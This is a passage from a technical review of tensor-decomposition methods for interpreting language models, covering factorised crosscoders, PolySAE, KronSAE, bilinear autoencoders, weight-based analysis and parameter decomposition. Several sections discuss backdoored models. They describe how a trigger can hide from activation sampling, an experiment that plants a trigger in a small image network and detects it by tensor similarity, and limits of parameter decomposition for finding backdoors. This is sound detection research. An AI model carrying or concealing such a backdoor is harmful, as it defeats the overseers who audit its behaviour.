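z[i] = S(Σ_ℓ Σ_j E[j,i,ℓ] · x_ℓ[j] + bias)

x̂_ℓ[j] = Σ_i D[j,i,ℓ] · z[i] + bias

The function S sets negative values to zero and keeps only the strongest latents, on average 64 per token in this study. E and D are tensors with three modes: hidden dimensions, latents and layers. Demou and colleagues write each of them as a CP decomposition:

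E[j,i,ℓ] = Σ_r w_r[j] · u_r[i] · v_r[ℓ]

Gradient descent then adjusts the factor vectors instead of the individual entries of E. The decoder has its own set of factor vectors. A second version, which produced most of the main results, uses a tensor ring instead of CP.

In the CP encoder, each component r sums the activations of the eight layers, weighted by v_r, and takes the dot product of the sum with w_r. This gives R numbers per token, one from each component. Each latent i then sums these R numbers using its own weights, u_1[i] to u_R[i].

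Latent i is therefore a mixture of components. Its direction at layer ℓ is Σ_r u_r[i] · v_r[ℓ] · w_r, which can change across layers even though each component's direction is fixed. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, the note that introduced crosscoders, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) found that the directions of most latents drift substantially across layers. This flexibility is useful because a CP decomposition of the activations themselves would need several components for each such feature.

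For Gemma2-2B, with 16,384 latents and eight layers, the encoder has the following number of weights:

- Unfactorised: 2,304 × 16,384 × 8 = 301,989,888
- CP with R = 16,153: 16,153 × (2,304 + 16,384 + 8) = 301,996,488

Demou and colleagues chose R to make the two numbers match, so this version saves no memory. It also hardly restricts the weights. Any tensor of this shape can be written as a sum of 2,304 × 8 = 18,432 components, one for each pair of hidden dimension and layer. In each component, w_r selects the hidden dimension, v_r selects the layer, and u_r lists every latent's weight for that pair. An R of 16,153 is 88% of 18,432. For the other three models in the study, the figure is between 89% and 95%.

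At this rank, CP is also no longer guaranteed to be unique. Domanov and De Lathauwer's condition covers at most 7 × 2,303 = 16,121 components for a tensor of this shape, slightly fewer than the 16,153 in use. R also exceeds the limit for the other three models.

### Latents that write to eight layers but read from two

Researchers had judged how many layers a latent spans by the length of its decoder vector at each layer. Lindsey and colleagues found many latents in an 18-layer model whose decoder vectors were long at most or all layers. Demou and colleagues measure this spread with norm coherence, the sum of the lengths divided by the largest length. With eight layers, it ranges from 1, for a latent with all its length at one layer, to 8, for a latent with equal lengths at all eight. It averaged above 7 for crosscoders trained on Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters.

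However, the decoder shows only where a latent writes, not what activates it. To find out which layers it reads from, Demou and colleagues set one layer's activations to zero at the crosscoder's input and measured the relative change in the latent's strength. They did this for each of the eight layers, then divided the sum of the changes by the largest. This second measure, functional coherence, averaged only about 2.

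The two measures can disagree. In an extreme case, a latent reads only from layer 12, but its decoder vectors have length 1 at all eight layers. Its norm coherence is 8, but its functional coherence is 1, because removing layer 12 stops it from activating and removing any other layer has no effect on it. The latent can still help reconstruct all eight layers, because neighbouring layers share much of their content.

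Factorising the weights left functional coherence at about 2. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction regardless of how few layers a latent reads from. With 16,153 components available, a latent can easily combine layer profiles so that they cancel at every layer but one.

Demou and colleagues therefore also hide layers during training. Each layer of the input disappears with a probability of 5%, independently for each token, but the crosscoder must still reconstruct all eight. Suppose a latent should have strength a. If it reads from a single layer, it loses everything on 5% of tokens, and its expected squared error is 0.05a². If it reads an eighth of its strength from each layer, the expected squared error is

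(0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95 / 8) a² ≈ 0.0084a²

which is about a sixth as large. Training therefore favours latents that read from many layers.

With both changes, functional coherence on Pythia-410M roughly doubled. Hiding layers from a standard crosscoder did not have this effect. Demou and colleagues argue that separate weights for each layer leave a latent no way to extend to layers it doesn't already use. This explanation seems incomplete, because gradient descent updates an active latent's encoder weights at every visible layer, including layers where those weights are near zero.

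Functional coherence describes how the dictionary represents the model, which may differ from how the model works. A feature that the model computes at layer 9 and then only passes on is present at all later layers, so its latent can score highly even though no other layer helped compute it. The formula also divides each change in a latent's activation by its original activation plus a tiny constant. If the average includes tokens where the latent was inactive, a few cases where removing a layer activates it could dominate the result.

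### Reconstruction and probing

Demou and colleagues compared the dictionaries on four models. For probing, they used six collections of labelled text, with categories such as professions, news topics and programming languages. For each category, they picked the single latent that best separated its texts from the rest, and calculated that latent's F1 score on held-out texts. Each table cell gives the mean squared reconstruction error, followed by the average F1 in percent.

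| | GPT-2 Small | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1.4B | Gemma2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, one layer | 0.53 / 65.7 | 0.03 / 65.0 | 0.22 / 64.6 | 1.58 / 64.8 |
| Standard crosscoder | 0.64 / 67.6 | 0.05 / 47.4 | 0.31 / 47.0 | 3.29 / 51.2 |
| CP | 0.32 / 74.3 | 0.03 / 77.5 | 0.22 / 76.2 | 2.05 / 79.0 |
| CP, hidden layers | 0.33 / 69.7 | 0.03 / 65.6 | 0.23 / 65.8 | 2.05 / 65.4 |
| Tensor ring | 0.32 / 78.3 | 0.03 / 74.3 | 0.22 / 78.4 | 2.03 / 81.9 |
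| Tensor ring, hidden layers | 0.33 / 73.5 | 0.03 / 68.1 | 0.23 / 71.2 | 2.07 / 73.0 |

On Gemma2-2B, the CP version trained without hiding layers reached a probing F1 of 79.0, compared with 51.2 for the standard crosscoder and 64.8 for the SAE. But if Gemma2-2B behaves like Pythia-410M, most latents in that version still depend on only about two layers. Hiding layers during training spreads the latents across more layers, but it lowered the CP score to 65.4, barely above the SAE. So far, CP has not combined high probing scores with latents that span many layers.

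The large gains over the standard crosscoder are hard to interpret. Multiplying out the factor vectors gives ordinary encoder and decoder tensors, so a standard crosscoder could have the same weights and the same error. It did worse because its training did not reach those weights. Hamreras, Singh and Orus (2025) show in *Position* that a layer built from a tensor network is equivalent to a stack of sparse linear layers. A single full matrix can represent anything such a stack can, but gradient descent may reach a different solution when training the stack. Demou and colleagues trained all their crosscoders with the same learning rate and the same amount of text. A longer or better-tuned run might help the standard version most, since Lindsey and colleagues found that crosscoders need about twice as much training computation as separate SAEs to reach the same loss.

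The comparison with the SAE has a different problem on Gemma2-2B: the SAE's scores are identical to those *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) gives for layer 19, but the crosscoders cover layers 9 to 16. On the other three models, the SAE's layer is among the crosscoder's eight, and the factorised versions did as well as the SAE or better on nearly every score, even though they had to describe eight layers with the same number of latents.

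Demou and colleagues also report a much larger gap between a latent's typical strengths inside and outside a category, up to hundreds of times that of the standard crosscoder. This gap depends on how the latent is scaled. Making a latent ten times as strong and its decoder vector a tenth as long widens the gap tenfold without changing the reconstruction, and training does not fix the length of the decoder vectors.

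The best evidence that the weights have low-rank structure comes from reducing R. On Pythia-410M, lowering R from 7,707 to 963 left the CP crosscoder with an eighth of the weights but raised its error by only about 40%. The tensor ring's error more than doubled at the same size. The small CP crosscoder still reconstructed the activations about as well as the full-size standard crosscoder.

### What the latents respond to

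To see how many latents had a clear meaning, Demou and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the tokens that activated each latent most strongly. The judge scored how well a shared concept explained the tokens, and how well a surface pattern such as punctuation or word endings did. A latent counted as semantic if it scored above 0.7 for the concept and below 0.3 for the pattern. These are the counts, out of 16,384 latents, for the standard crosscoder and for the tensor ring version with hidden layers:

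| | Semantic, standard | Semantic, factorised | Surface, standard | Surface, factorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 160 | 2,045 | 2,948 | 5,934 |
| Pythia-410M | 128 | 1,324 | 3,184 | 9,074 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 399 | 1,195 | 8,693 | 8,925 |
| Gemma2-2B | 405 | 3,319 | 6,624 | 4,153 |

The number of semantic latents rose on every model, but they never made up more than about a fifth of the dictionary. On Gemma2-2B, a latent for US states and cities had a functional coherence of 6.9, while a digit detector had 1.0. These are selected examples, so they don't show how closely meaning and coherence are related.

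Demou and colleagues warn that such a cheap judge can't always distinguish shared meaning from shared grammatical role. The judge also received only the strongest activations, and a latent with a clear theme there can still activate more weakly on unrelated text. They report no judge counts for the CP version.

Training on Gemma2-2B took 42 hours on one data-centre GPU, and factorisation added less than 10% to the training time. The whole study took about 1,500 GPU hours. Each main result comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. All eight layers come from the middle of their models, and Demou and colleagues did not test a larger dictionary.

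### Adding products of latents

PolySAE uses a tensor for a different purpose. In an ordinary SAE, a latent adds the same direction whatever else is active, so the contributions of "star" and "coffee" add up to the same thing whether the text is about Starbucks or about an astronomer's breakfast. Koromilas and colleagues keep the ordinary encoder but add products of latents to the decoder:

x̂ = b + Σ_i z[i] a_i + λ Σ_r (Σ_i U[i,r] z[i])² c_r + a similar term with cubes

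Multiplying out the square gives each pair of latents i and j a direction proportional to Σ_r U[i,r] U[j,r] c_r. The directions of all pairs form a latents × latents × hidden dimensions tensor, and the formula is a CP decomposition of that tensor with two of the three factor vectors equal in each component. With 16,384 latents there are about 134 million pairs, too many to learn a separate direction for each. About 64 components are enough in practice, and together with the cubes they add about 3% to the size of a GPT-2 dictionary.

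Unlike the crosscoder's 16,153 components, these 64 can satisfy Kruskal's condition, which requires the k-ranks to add up to at least 130. The columns of U are orthogonal by design, so if the vectors c_r are linearly independent, the k-ranks add up to 192. The trained tensor would then determine its components uniquely. However, Koromilas and colleagues interpret pairs of latents rather than the 64 components, so we don't yet know whether the components mean anything.

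PolySAE scored about 8 points higher than SAEs on probing F1, averaged across the same four models and three rules for choosing the active latents, with little change in reconstruction error. The gain was smallest on the largest model, Gemma2-2B, at about 3 points (0.7 to 4.7 depending on the rule), compared with about 12 on GPT-2 Small.

The evidence that the products capture combined meanings is weaker. The strength of PolySAE's link between two latents barely correlates with how often they are active together (0.06). Koromilas and colleagues take this as a sign that the links reflect composition rather than co-occurrence, but random links would show no correlation either. GPT-4o-mini also scored 70,000 linked pairs on how well they matched the combined concept, and 8,550 of them (12%) scored above 0.9. Without the corresponding rate for random pairs, it is hard to say whether 12% is high.

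Koromilas and colleagues used PolySAE to steer GPT-2 Small towards 27 combined concepts, such as "Keystone" from "Canada" and "oil". For each concept, they added a_i + a_j, the sum of the two latents' ordinary directions. This moved the target word up the model's ranking in 230 of 324 cases and did better than an ordinary SAE for 21 of the 27 concepts. The result suggests that PolySAE learns better individual latents, but it doesn't test the directions of the pairs. The comparison also favours PolySAE because they took the concepts from examples that it had already captured well.

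### Building latents from pairs

Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, put the products in the encoder. Their design, KronSAE, first computes a smaller number of pre-latents and divides them into groups called heads. Each head has m pre-latents with strengths p_1 to p_m and n others with strengths q_1 to q_n, all at least zero. Every pair produces one latent:

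z[i,j] = √(p_i · q_j)

A latent can be active only if both of its pre-latents are. With m = n = 4, each head turns 8 pre-latents into 16 latents, so the encoder for a dictionary of 16,384 latents computes only 8,192 pre-latents. The decoder still has a separate direction for every latent.

The grid of latents within a head is the outer product of two vectors, the square roots of the p_i and of the q_j. For each token, it therefore has the form of a single component with two modes. This causes false activations when two pairs are present at once. Suppose one head's pre-latents stand for colours and shapes, and a text mentions a red square and a blue circle. The latents for "red circle" and "blue square" become active too. Because z[1,2] · z[2,1] = z[1,1] · z[2,2], the stronger of the two false latents is at least as strong as the weaker true one. Keeping only the strongest latents therefore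 can't reliably remove the false ones.

In tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, this restriction reduced reconstruction quality only slightly. Kurochkin and colleagues cut the encoder's computation by more than 40% while losing less than 1% of the explained variance. Most KronSAE versions also reduced feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on cases that a more specific one covers. For example, a latent for words that start with L might not activate on "Lion" because another latent handles that word.

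The latents scored higher on automatic interpretability than those of an ordinary SAE, and much higher than the pre-latents. One pre-latent responded to the suffix "-like", to compass directions and to spiritual ideas. Combining it with a pre-latent for geographical terms gave a latent for geographical directions, as a logical "and" would. Combining it with one for names and abbreviations gave a latent for steroids and hormones, which neither pre-latent's description would predict. The parts of the factorisation may therefore be harder to interpret than the latents built from them.

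### Latents for curves and planes

Bilinear autoencoders change the shape of the feature itself. The strength of an SAE latent depends on how far an activation x extends in one direction. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) make it a sum of products:

z[i] = Σ_r C[i,r] · (p_r · x) · (q_r · x)

Here p_r and q_r are directions that all latents share, and C[i,r] is the weight of product r in latent i. This is again a CP decomposition of a tensor, here with shape latents × hidden dimensions × hidden dimensions. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, with 1,024 hidden dimensions and 8,192 latents, the full tensor would have 8.6 billion entries. Dooms and colleagues use 16,384 components, which contain 168 million numbers in total. In their preferred version, only 0.1% of the entries of C are nonzero.

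The design suits curved concepts, which SAEs often split into many latents. If the days of the week lie on a circle in the plane of two directions p_1 and p_2, the latent (p_1 · x)² + (p_2 · x)² is equally strong for every day. Its strength indicates that the text mentions a day, and the position within the plane indicates which one. However, x and −x give the same result, so such a latent alone can't distinguish a direction from its opposite.

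The autoencoder reconstructs the table of all products x[j] · x[k] instead of x. This table has about a million entries per token, but training never has to build it. The squared error can be written as

zᵀKz − 2‖z‖² + ‖x‖⁴

where K records how much each pair of latents overlaps. It comes from the overlaps between components, (p_r · p_s) × (q_r · q_s), the same formula as for the matrix V in alternating least squares. As with V, its size grows with the square of the number of latents. Processing K in blocks saves memory but not computation.

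Dooms and colleagues trained each autoencoder on about 8 million tokens in 15 minutes on a consumer graphics card. They report that, at most layers, their autoencoders had lower errors than an SAE with 32 active latents. The setup of the comparison favours their method, because they measured the error on the products, which the SAE was not trained to reconstruct, and set no limit on the number of active bilinear latents.

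In the preferred version, five dimensions were enough to describe most latents. Some latents had clear themes, such as years or words related to the United States. But when Dooms and colleagues changed only the sparsity penalty, individual latents agreed by 15 to 50%, even though autoencoders with similar penalties covered over 90% of the same space. They left interventions on the latents to future work.

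### Which assumptions remain, and what a larger model would need

| Design | What it factorises | What it assumes | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorised masked crosscoder | Weights across layers | Latents share directions and layer profiles | Gemma2-2B |
| PolySAE | Directions of pairs and triples of latents | A few dozen patterns cover most interactions | Gemma2-2B |
| KronSAE | Strengths of latents within a head | Specific features are overlaps of broader ones | Gemma-2-2B |
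| Bilinear autoencoder | Products of hidden dimensions | Concepts fill small subspaces, and overall sign is irrelevant | Llama-3.2-1B |

These designs process each token separately, so they don't require words to line up across prompts, which is the CP assumption that ordinary text violates most clearly. However, they also lose the position profiles that a CP decomposition of activations would provide. *Crosscoding Through Time* restores position information with a crosscoder that takes several tokens as input instead of several layers. This crosscoder beat other dictionaries on both synthetic tests but on only two of four realistic ones.

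Factorised weights could save the most in larger models. A standard crosscoder's encoder needs d × L weights for each latent, where L is the number of layers, while the CP version needs R weights per latent plus a small shared part. For the trillion-parameter model imagined earlier, with 64 layers and a d of 8,192, the standard encoder needs 524,288 weights per latent. With 16 million latents, as in the GPT-4 dictionary, it would have about 8 trillion weights, eight times as many as the model itself. At R = 16,000, the CP encoder would have about 260 billion.

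It could then pass on only 16,000 numbers per token from the 524,288 it reads. This reduction of about 33-fold is far larger than in any of the published experiments, and the eightfold reduction on Pythia-410M already raised the error by 40%. Neighbouring layers share much of their content, so less information might be lost than the ratio suggests, but no one seems to have measured this.

Simpler methods than factorisation can also save computation. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) speeds up the training of cross-layer transcoders, which are dictionaries that read from one layer and predict what the feed-forward steps of that layer and later ones add. It shares a fixed number of active latents among all the layers, so layers that are harder to reconstruct can use more of them. This makes each training step 2.9 times as fast and gives a lower error than the methods it was compared with, without tensor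 factorisation.

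## Does decomposing weights instead of activations avoid the difficulty?

Decomposing weights avoids only part of the difficulty. A model's weights are the same for every input text, so a researcher who decomposes them doesn't have to line up words across prompts or choose which prompts to sample. But the exact tensor methods work only for models with a special design, and most researchers still need text to find out which parts of the weights matter.

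*Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for analyzing weights. The paper argues that activations can show which features are present but not how the model computes them, and that conclusions from one dataset may fail on another. For example, a model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a certain trigger. If none of the sampled prompts contains the trigger, their activations may show no sign of the backdoor, but it must still be somewhere in the weights.

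### A layer that is already a CP decomposition

In an ordinary feed-forward step, also called an MLP, each neuron typically applies a curved function to one weighted sum of the activation's entries. In a bilinear layer, each neuron instead computes two weighted sums and multiplies them. For an activation x, the layer computes

output = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx))

where W, V and P are weight matrices and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If w_h and v_h are the h-th rows of W and V, and p_h is the h-th column of P, neuron h adds (w_h · x)(v_h · x) p_h to the output. Multiplying this out gives

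output[k] = Σ_i Σ_j B[k,i,j] · x[i] · x[j], with B[k,i,j] = Σ_h p_h[k] · w_h[i] · v_h[j]

B is a tensor with one output mode and two input modes, and its formula is a CP decomposition with one component per neuron. This decomposition is exact, so it avoids the fitting error that was a serious problem for the uniqueness of components fitted to activations.

However, these components are the layer's neurons, so the CP form alone does not reveal any new parts. It also may not be unique. In the smallest language model that Pearce and colleagues studied, all three modes have length 512 and each layer has 2,048 neurons. Kruskal's condition guarantees uniqueness if the k-ranks add up to at least 4,098, but here their sum can't exceed 1,536. The components could still be unique, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

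Different tensors can also compute the same function, because swapping w_h and v_h changes B but not the product of the two sums. Pearce and colleagues remove this ambiguity by averaging B[k,i,j] and B[k,j,i].

### Eigenvectors for a chosen output

To get parts other than neurons, Pearce and colleagues choose a direction u in the output, such as the direction that raises the score of one answer. Weighting the slices of B by the entries of u gives a symmetric matrix Q. If its eigenvectors are e_1 to e_d and its eigenvalues are λ_1 to λ_d, then

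u · output = xᵀQx = Σ_i λ_i (e_i · x)²

If only a few eigenvalues are large, a few directions explain most of what the layer does along u.

Suppose x has two entries, n for negation and b for negative sentiment, and the output along u is n × b, which responds to phrases like "not bad". Q then has the eigenvectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), with eigenvalues 0.5 and −0.5. For n = 1 and b = 0, the eigenvectors contribute 0.25 and −0.25 to the output, which cancel. For n = b = 1, they contribute 1 and 0. The eigenvectors describe the computation exactly, but one is the sum of the two concepts and the other is their difference, so neither represents negation or sentiment alone.

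Pearce and colleagues found almost this pattern in a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. One output feature became active on words such as "not" and raised the probability of positive words. Its matrix had two eigenvalues that stood out from the rest, 0.62 and −0.66. The feature's strength computed from those two eigenvectors alone correlated with its true strength at 0.66, or at 0.76 when the feature was active. The researchers say they picked this example because it was clear.

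The method worked better on images. In small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, the leading eigenvectors for a digit resembled its strokes, and keeping only a handful per digit preserved nearly all the accuracy. Separately trained networks of the same size had similar leading eigenvectors, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. In a test with a known answer, a network had learned to detect images that resembled one picture or its negative. Its weights had one large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector showed the picture. But networks trained without added noise had eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels at the edge, so exact access to the weights doesn't guarantee readable parts.

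The main difficulty is choosing the output directions. A digit classifier has ten natural ones, one for each digit, but the middle of a language model has no such list, so Pearce and colleagues took the directions from SAEs trained on text. In three language models of up to 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors reproduced the strength of most active SAE latents with a correlation above 0.75. This result depended heavily on the SAE. When they trained one 16 times as long, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the SAE's reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The simple structure therefore comes partly from the SAE, which depends on the text used to train it.

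A researcher can avoid SAEs by flattening the two input modes of B into one and applying a singular value decomposition. For the digits, the first output direction roughly separated those with a vertical line from those with a horizontal one. Pearce and colleagues did not find these directions much easier to interpret than the digits themselves.

### Comparing two networks without running them

The tensor B determines a bilinear layer's output for every possible input, so a researcher can compare two layers from their weights alone. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, call their measure tensor similarity. For a single output, let Q₁ and Q₂ be the symmetric matrices of the two layers. If the entries of x are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the average product of the two outputs is

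E[(xᵀQ₁x)(xᵀQ₂x)] = 2 Σ_i Σ_j Q₁[i,j] · Q₂[i,j] + (Σ_i Q₁[i,i]) · (Σ_i Q₂[i,i])

Dividing by the sizes of the two functions, measured in the same way, gives a number between −1 and 1. It equals 1 only if one function is a positive multiple of the other.

For example, a neuron with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) computes x₁x₂, and so does a neuron with w = (0, 1) and v = (1, 0). Comparing the weights entry by entry gives a cosine of 0, but the tensor similarity is 1.

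Decomposing weights allows one part of validation to be done algebraically. If a researcher claims that 50 components are enough to describe a layer with 2,048 neurons, tensor similarity measures how closely those components match the whole layer, including on inputs that no one has sampled.

The similarity with the layer doesn't show that any of the 50 components is meaningful. If someone divides the 2,048 neurons into two random groups, the groups together have a similarity of 1 with the layer, even if neither group is meaningful.

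Each bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial a network computes, so ten layers give a polynomial of degree 1,024, whose tensor has 1,025 modes and is far too large to write out. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues instead calculate similarity layer by layer, using a few matrix products for each. This removes the ambiguities within each layer but not those that span several layers. For example, one network might compute x₁x₂ and square it, while another squares x₁ and x₂ separately and multiplies the results. Both compute x₁²x₂², but the layer-by-layer calculation gives them a similarity of 0. So for deep networks, a low score doesn't show that two functions differ, although a score of 1 does show that they agree.

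### Tests of tensor similarity

In the most relevant experiment, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues put a backdoor into a one-layer network that reads house numbers. A small black diamond in the corner of an image made the network answer "9" in 96% of cases, while its accuracy on clean images stayed above 80%. They compared saved versions of the network from before and after they added the backdoor. The table shows how much more similar versions were within each period than between periods, so a larger gap is a clearer sign of the backdoor.

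| What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weights, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the answer "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity gave a clearer signal than the two alternatives that didn't require the trigger, and the signal was correct. But it didn't identify the trigger, and it needed a version of the network from before the change.

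Averaging over normally distributed inputs also gives equal weight to all directions, including those that real data may never use. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested this with small networks that find the second-largest of four numbers. For eight of nine input distributions, tensor similarity correlated above 0.9 with output similarity on that distribution. For the ninth, in which one of the numbers was always −10, the correlation was only 0.61, because many weights had no effect on the answer. A language model's activations may resemble the ninth case, since a few hidden dimensions have much larger values than the rest. Two language models could then get a low similarity score because of differences that don't affect their outputs on real text.

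The language test used a two-layer model with 2.9 million parameters and no feed-forward steps. Tensor similarity distinguished stages of its training that other measures did not, but results from a model this small provide little evidence about large models.

### Changing the model to fit the method

Tensor similarity doesn't apply to most deployed language models because they aren't polynomials. Their attention steps use softmax, which exponentiates scores and divides by the total, and their feed-forward steps use other nonpolynomial functions.

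One reply is to build models with bilinear feed-forward steps. Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer models of this kind and compared them with six-layer models that use SwiGLU, the usual choice in recent open models. The prediction loss was 1.337 for the bilinear version and 1.321 for SwiGLU after the same amount of text, and 1.337 and 1.336 after the same training time. They also converted TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually removing the curved function during further training. After 400 million tokens its loss was 2.217, compared with 2.168 for a copy that they trained further without the change.

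The converted TinyLlama still has softmax attention, so it isn't a polynomial as a whole. Bilinear attention replaces softmax with the product of two simpler attention patterns. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Logan Riggs, one of the paper's authors, as evidence that transformers of this kind also perform comparably to standard ones. Even if the new design performs only slightly worse, developers would have to adopt it, and studying a converted copy doesn't explain the original model.

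### Replacing a layer, or fixing the text

Another approach is to leave the model unchanged and train a replacement for one layer that is easier to interpret. Transcoders do this with a very wide layer in which only a few latents are active on each token. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a mixture of decoders, which keeps about as many neurons as the original layer and adds thousands of experts, each with its own linear map from those neurons to the output. Only a few experts are active on each token.

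For GPT-2 Small, with 3,072 neurons, 768 output dimensions and 21,490 experts, separate maps would require 51 billion weights. Oldfield and colleagues therefore factorise the experts × neurons × outputs tensor:

M[n,h,k] = C[n,k] · D[h,k]

This is a CP decomposition with one component per output dimension, and it needs only 19 million weights. All experts share the map D, and each rescales D's outputs differently.

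In four models of up to 3 billion parameters, these replacements increased the model's prediction loss less than transcoders of about the same size did, at every level of sparsity. Oldfield and colleagues found that the experts worked about as well as transcoder latents for detecting topics and steering the model's text. But the neurons z are not sparse, contribute to every output, and are left uninterpreted. One expert also tends to be active on every token. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from unexplained computation. Training each replacement took 480 million tokens.

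*TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) analyses ordinary transformers one input text at a time. It records the attention patterns, the normalisation scales and the ratio of each neuron's output to its input for that text. With these held constant, the rest of the computation is linear, apart from constant terms. The whole model can then be written as a four-mode tensor whose entries show how much each hidden dimension at each input position contributes to each hidden dimension at each output position.

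The tensor is different for every text, so this approach gives up the main advantage of weights. For a 100-token prompt in LLaMA-3-8B, the tensor would have 1.7 × 10¹¹ entries and take up 336 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. Atad and colleagues computed only the part for a single output position, and memory still limited them to models of up to 1 billion parameters.

They did not split the tensor into components. In one test, they averaged the tensors of three examples of a relation, such as the one between a teacher and a school. On most relations, the average predicted the model's answers to new examples better than an earlier linear method did. They could average only examples with the same number of tokens, so the alignment problem returned. In another test, they used the tensor to find the tokens whose removal would change the model's internal state most. This worked well for models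 that read a text in both directions. For Pythia-1B, which predicts the next token, a simple average of adjusted attention patterns did as well as the tensor.

### Splitting the weights of an ordinary transformer

Adversarial parameter decomposition needs neither a special architecture nor a fixed text. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire, split every weight matrix into a sum of outer products, which they call subcomponents. A matrix has only two modes, so infinitely many such sums exist. The method uses the model's behaviour to choose among them:

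1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of many subcomponents plus a small remainder.
2. Train a second network to estimate, for every token, how necessary each subcomponent is.
3. Weaken the unnecessary subcomponents, sometimes by random amounts and sometimes by amounts that an adversary has chosen to do the most damage. Measure how much the model's predictions change.
4. Adjust the subcomponents and the estimates so that the predictions change little and few subcomponents are necessary on each token.

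Weakening the unnecessary subcomponents in many different combinations prevents the method from fitting a separate subcomponent to every text and classifying the others as unnecessary. It could do this if it only ever switched them all off together.

Braun and colleagues applied this to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters and ordinary softmax attention and neurons. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents they allowed, and on average 205 were necessary on each token. The table shows the model's prediction loss with different subcomponents switched on. The last column gives the share of the original training computation that would produce an equally good model.

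| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unnecessary ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with necessity above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with necessity above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 scored about 10% on the same scale after replacing activations at a single layer. Braun and colleagues replaced all 24 matrices they decomposed with subcomponents, though in a far smaller model.

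The number of subcomponents in use stayed about the same when Braun and colleagues allowed half, twice or four times as many. CP lacks this stability because changing R can alter every component. A language model judge also rated the subcomponents about as coherent as transcoder latents, excluding those with a necessity below 0.1.

The adversarial test was harder to pass. When the adversary took 20 steps to find the worst combination, the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions was 0.83, where 0 means they are identical. With 160 steps, it was 25. Braun and colleagues want more robustness than this, but they don't know how much a faithful decomposition should have.

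The adversary matters because a small set of subcomponents can reproduce an output without accounting for most of the computation behind it. For example, after "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.59. Six subcomponents alone raise this to 0.90, but it falls below 0.0005 when an adversary can partly restore the other subcomponents. With a set of 150 subcomponents, the probability under the adversary is 0.44. CP components could have the same problem.

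Braun and colleagues also changed one subcomponent by hand so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects, and they had chosen a task that suited their method.

Parameter decomposition still depends on a sample of text, because the model's behaviour on that text determines which subcomponents count as necessary. If a backdoor's trigger never appears in the sample, the weights that implement the backdoor never count as necessary, and the training does not favour separating them from the rest.

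## Would the same components come back, and would noise produce them too?

Kadali and Papalexakis reported no repeated fits and no comparison with randomised data for their jailbreak components. No one else seems to have run such tests on a CP decomposition of language model activations. The tests come mostly from chemistry, neuroscience and research on SAEs, and they take little computing time at R = 20.

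### Predicting hidden entries

A larger R lets CP fit the data more closely, even if the extra components only describe noise. To check for this, a researcher can hide part of the tensor, fit CP to the rest, and see how well the components predict the hidden part:

held-out error = √( Σ (X[i,t,k] − X̂[i,t,k])² / Σ X[i,t,k]² )

Both sums run over the hidden entries only, and X̂ is the reconstruction. As R grows, the error on the visible entries keeps falling, but the error on the hidden entries usually starts to rise once the added components mostly fit noise.

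*Initial conditions combine with sensory evidence to induce decision-related dynamics*, a study of premotor cortex, hid a random 25% of the data. Hiding random entries of language model activations would make the test too easy. Suppose two neighbouring tokens in one prompt have nearly the same activation, and CP uses one component for those two tokens alone. If a number is hidden for one token, the component can usually recover it from the other. The component then predicts hidden entries well, although it describes only a single phrase.

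Hiding whole blocks prevents this. Pellegrino, Cayco-Gajic and Chadwick (2023), in *Low Tensor Rank Learning of Neural Dynamics*, hid blocks of 100 milliseconds by 50 trials in recordings from a monkey's motor cortex. They measured the error only in the interior of each block, because the edges resemble the visible data beside them. For activations, a block could cover 16 consecutive positions in a group of prompts, across all hidden dimensions. Variants of one prompt template should go into the same group.

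A researcher can't hide an entire prompt, because CP would have no data from which to estimate the components' strengths in that prompt. Hiding a smaller block can cause the same problem for a single component. In the small tensor from the beginning of the report, component 2 is zero at position 1, so hiding position 2 of prompt 2 removes all evidence of component 2's strength in that prompt.

A low held-out error shows that the fitted patterns extend to data not used in the fit. But a few averages may also give a low error, so the fair comparison is with a prediction from the average activation of each prompt and each position. Good predictions can also come from the wrong components. *Temporal Link Prediction using Matrix and Tensor Factorizations* (2010) fitted CP to artificial data with known components and heavy noise. The fitted components scored only about 0.52 for similarity to the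 true ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, yet they predicted later time periods very well.

### Core consistency

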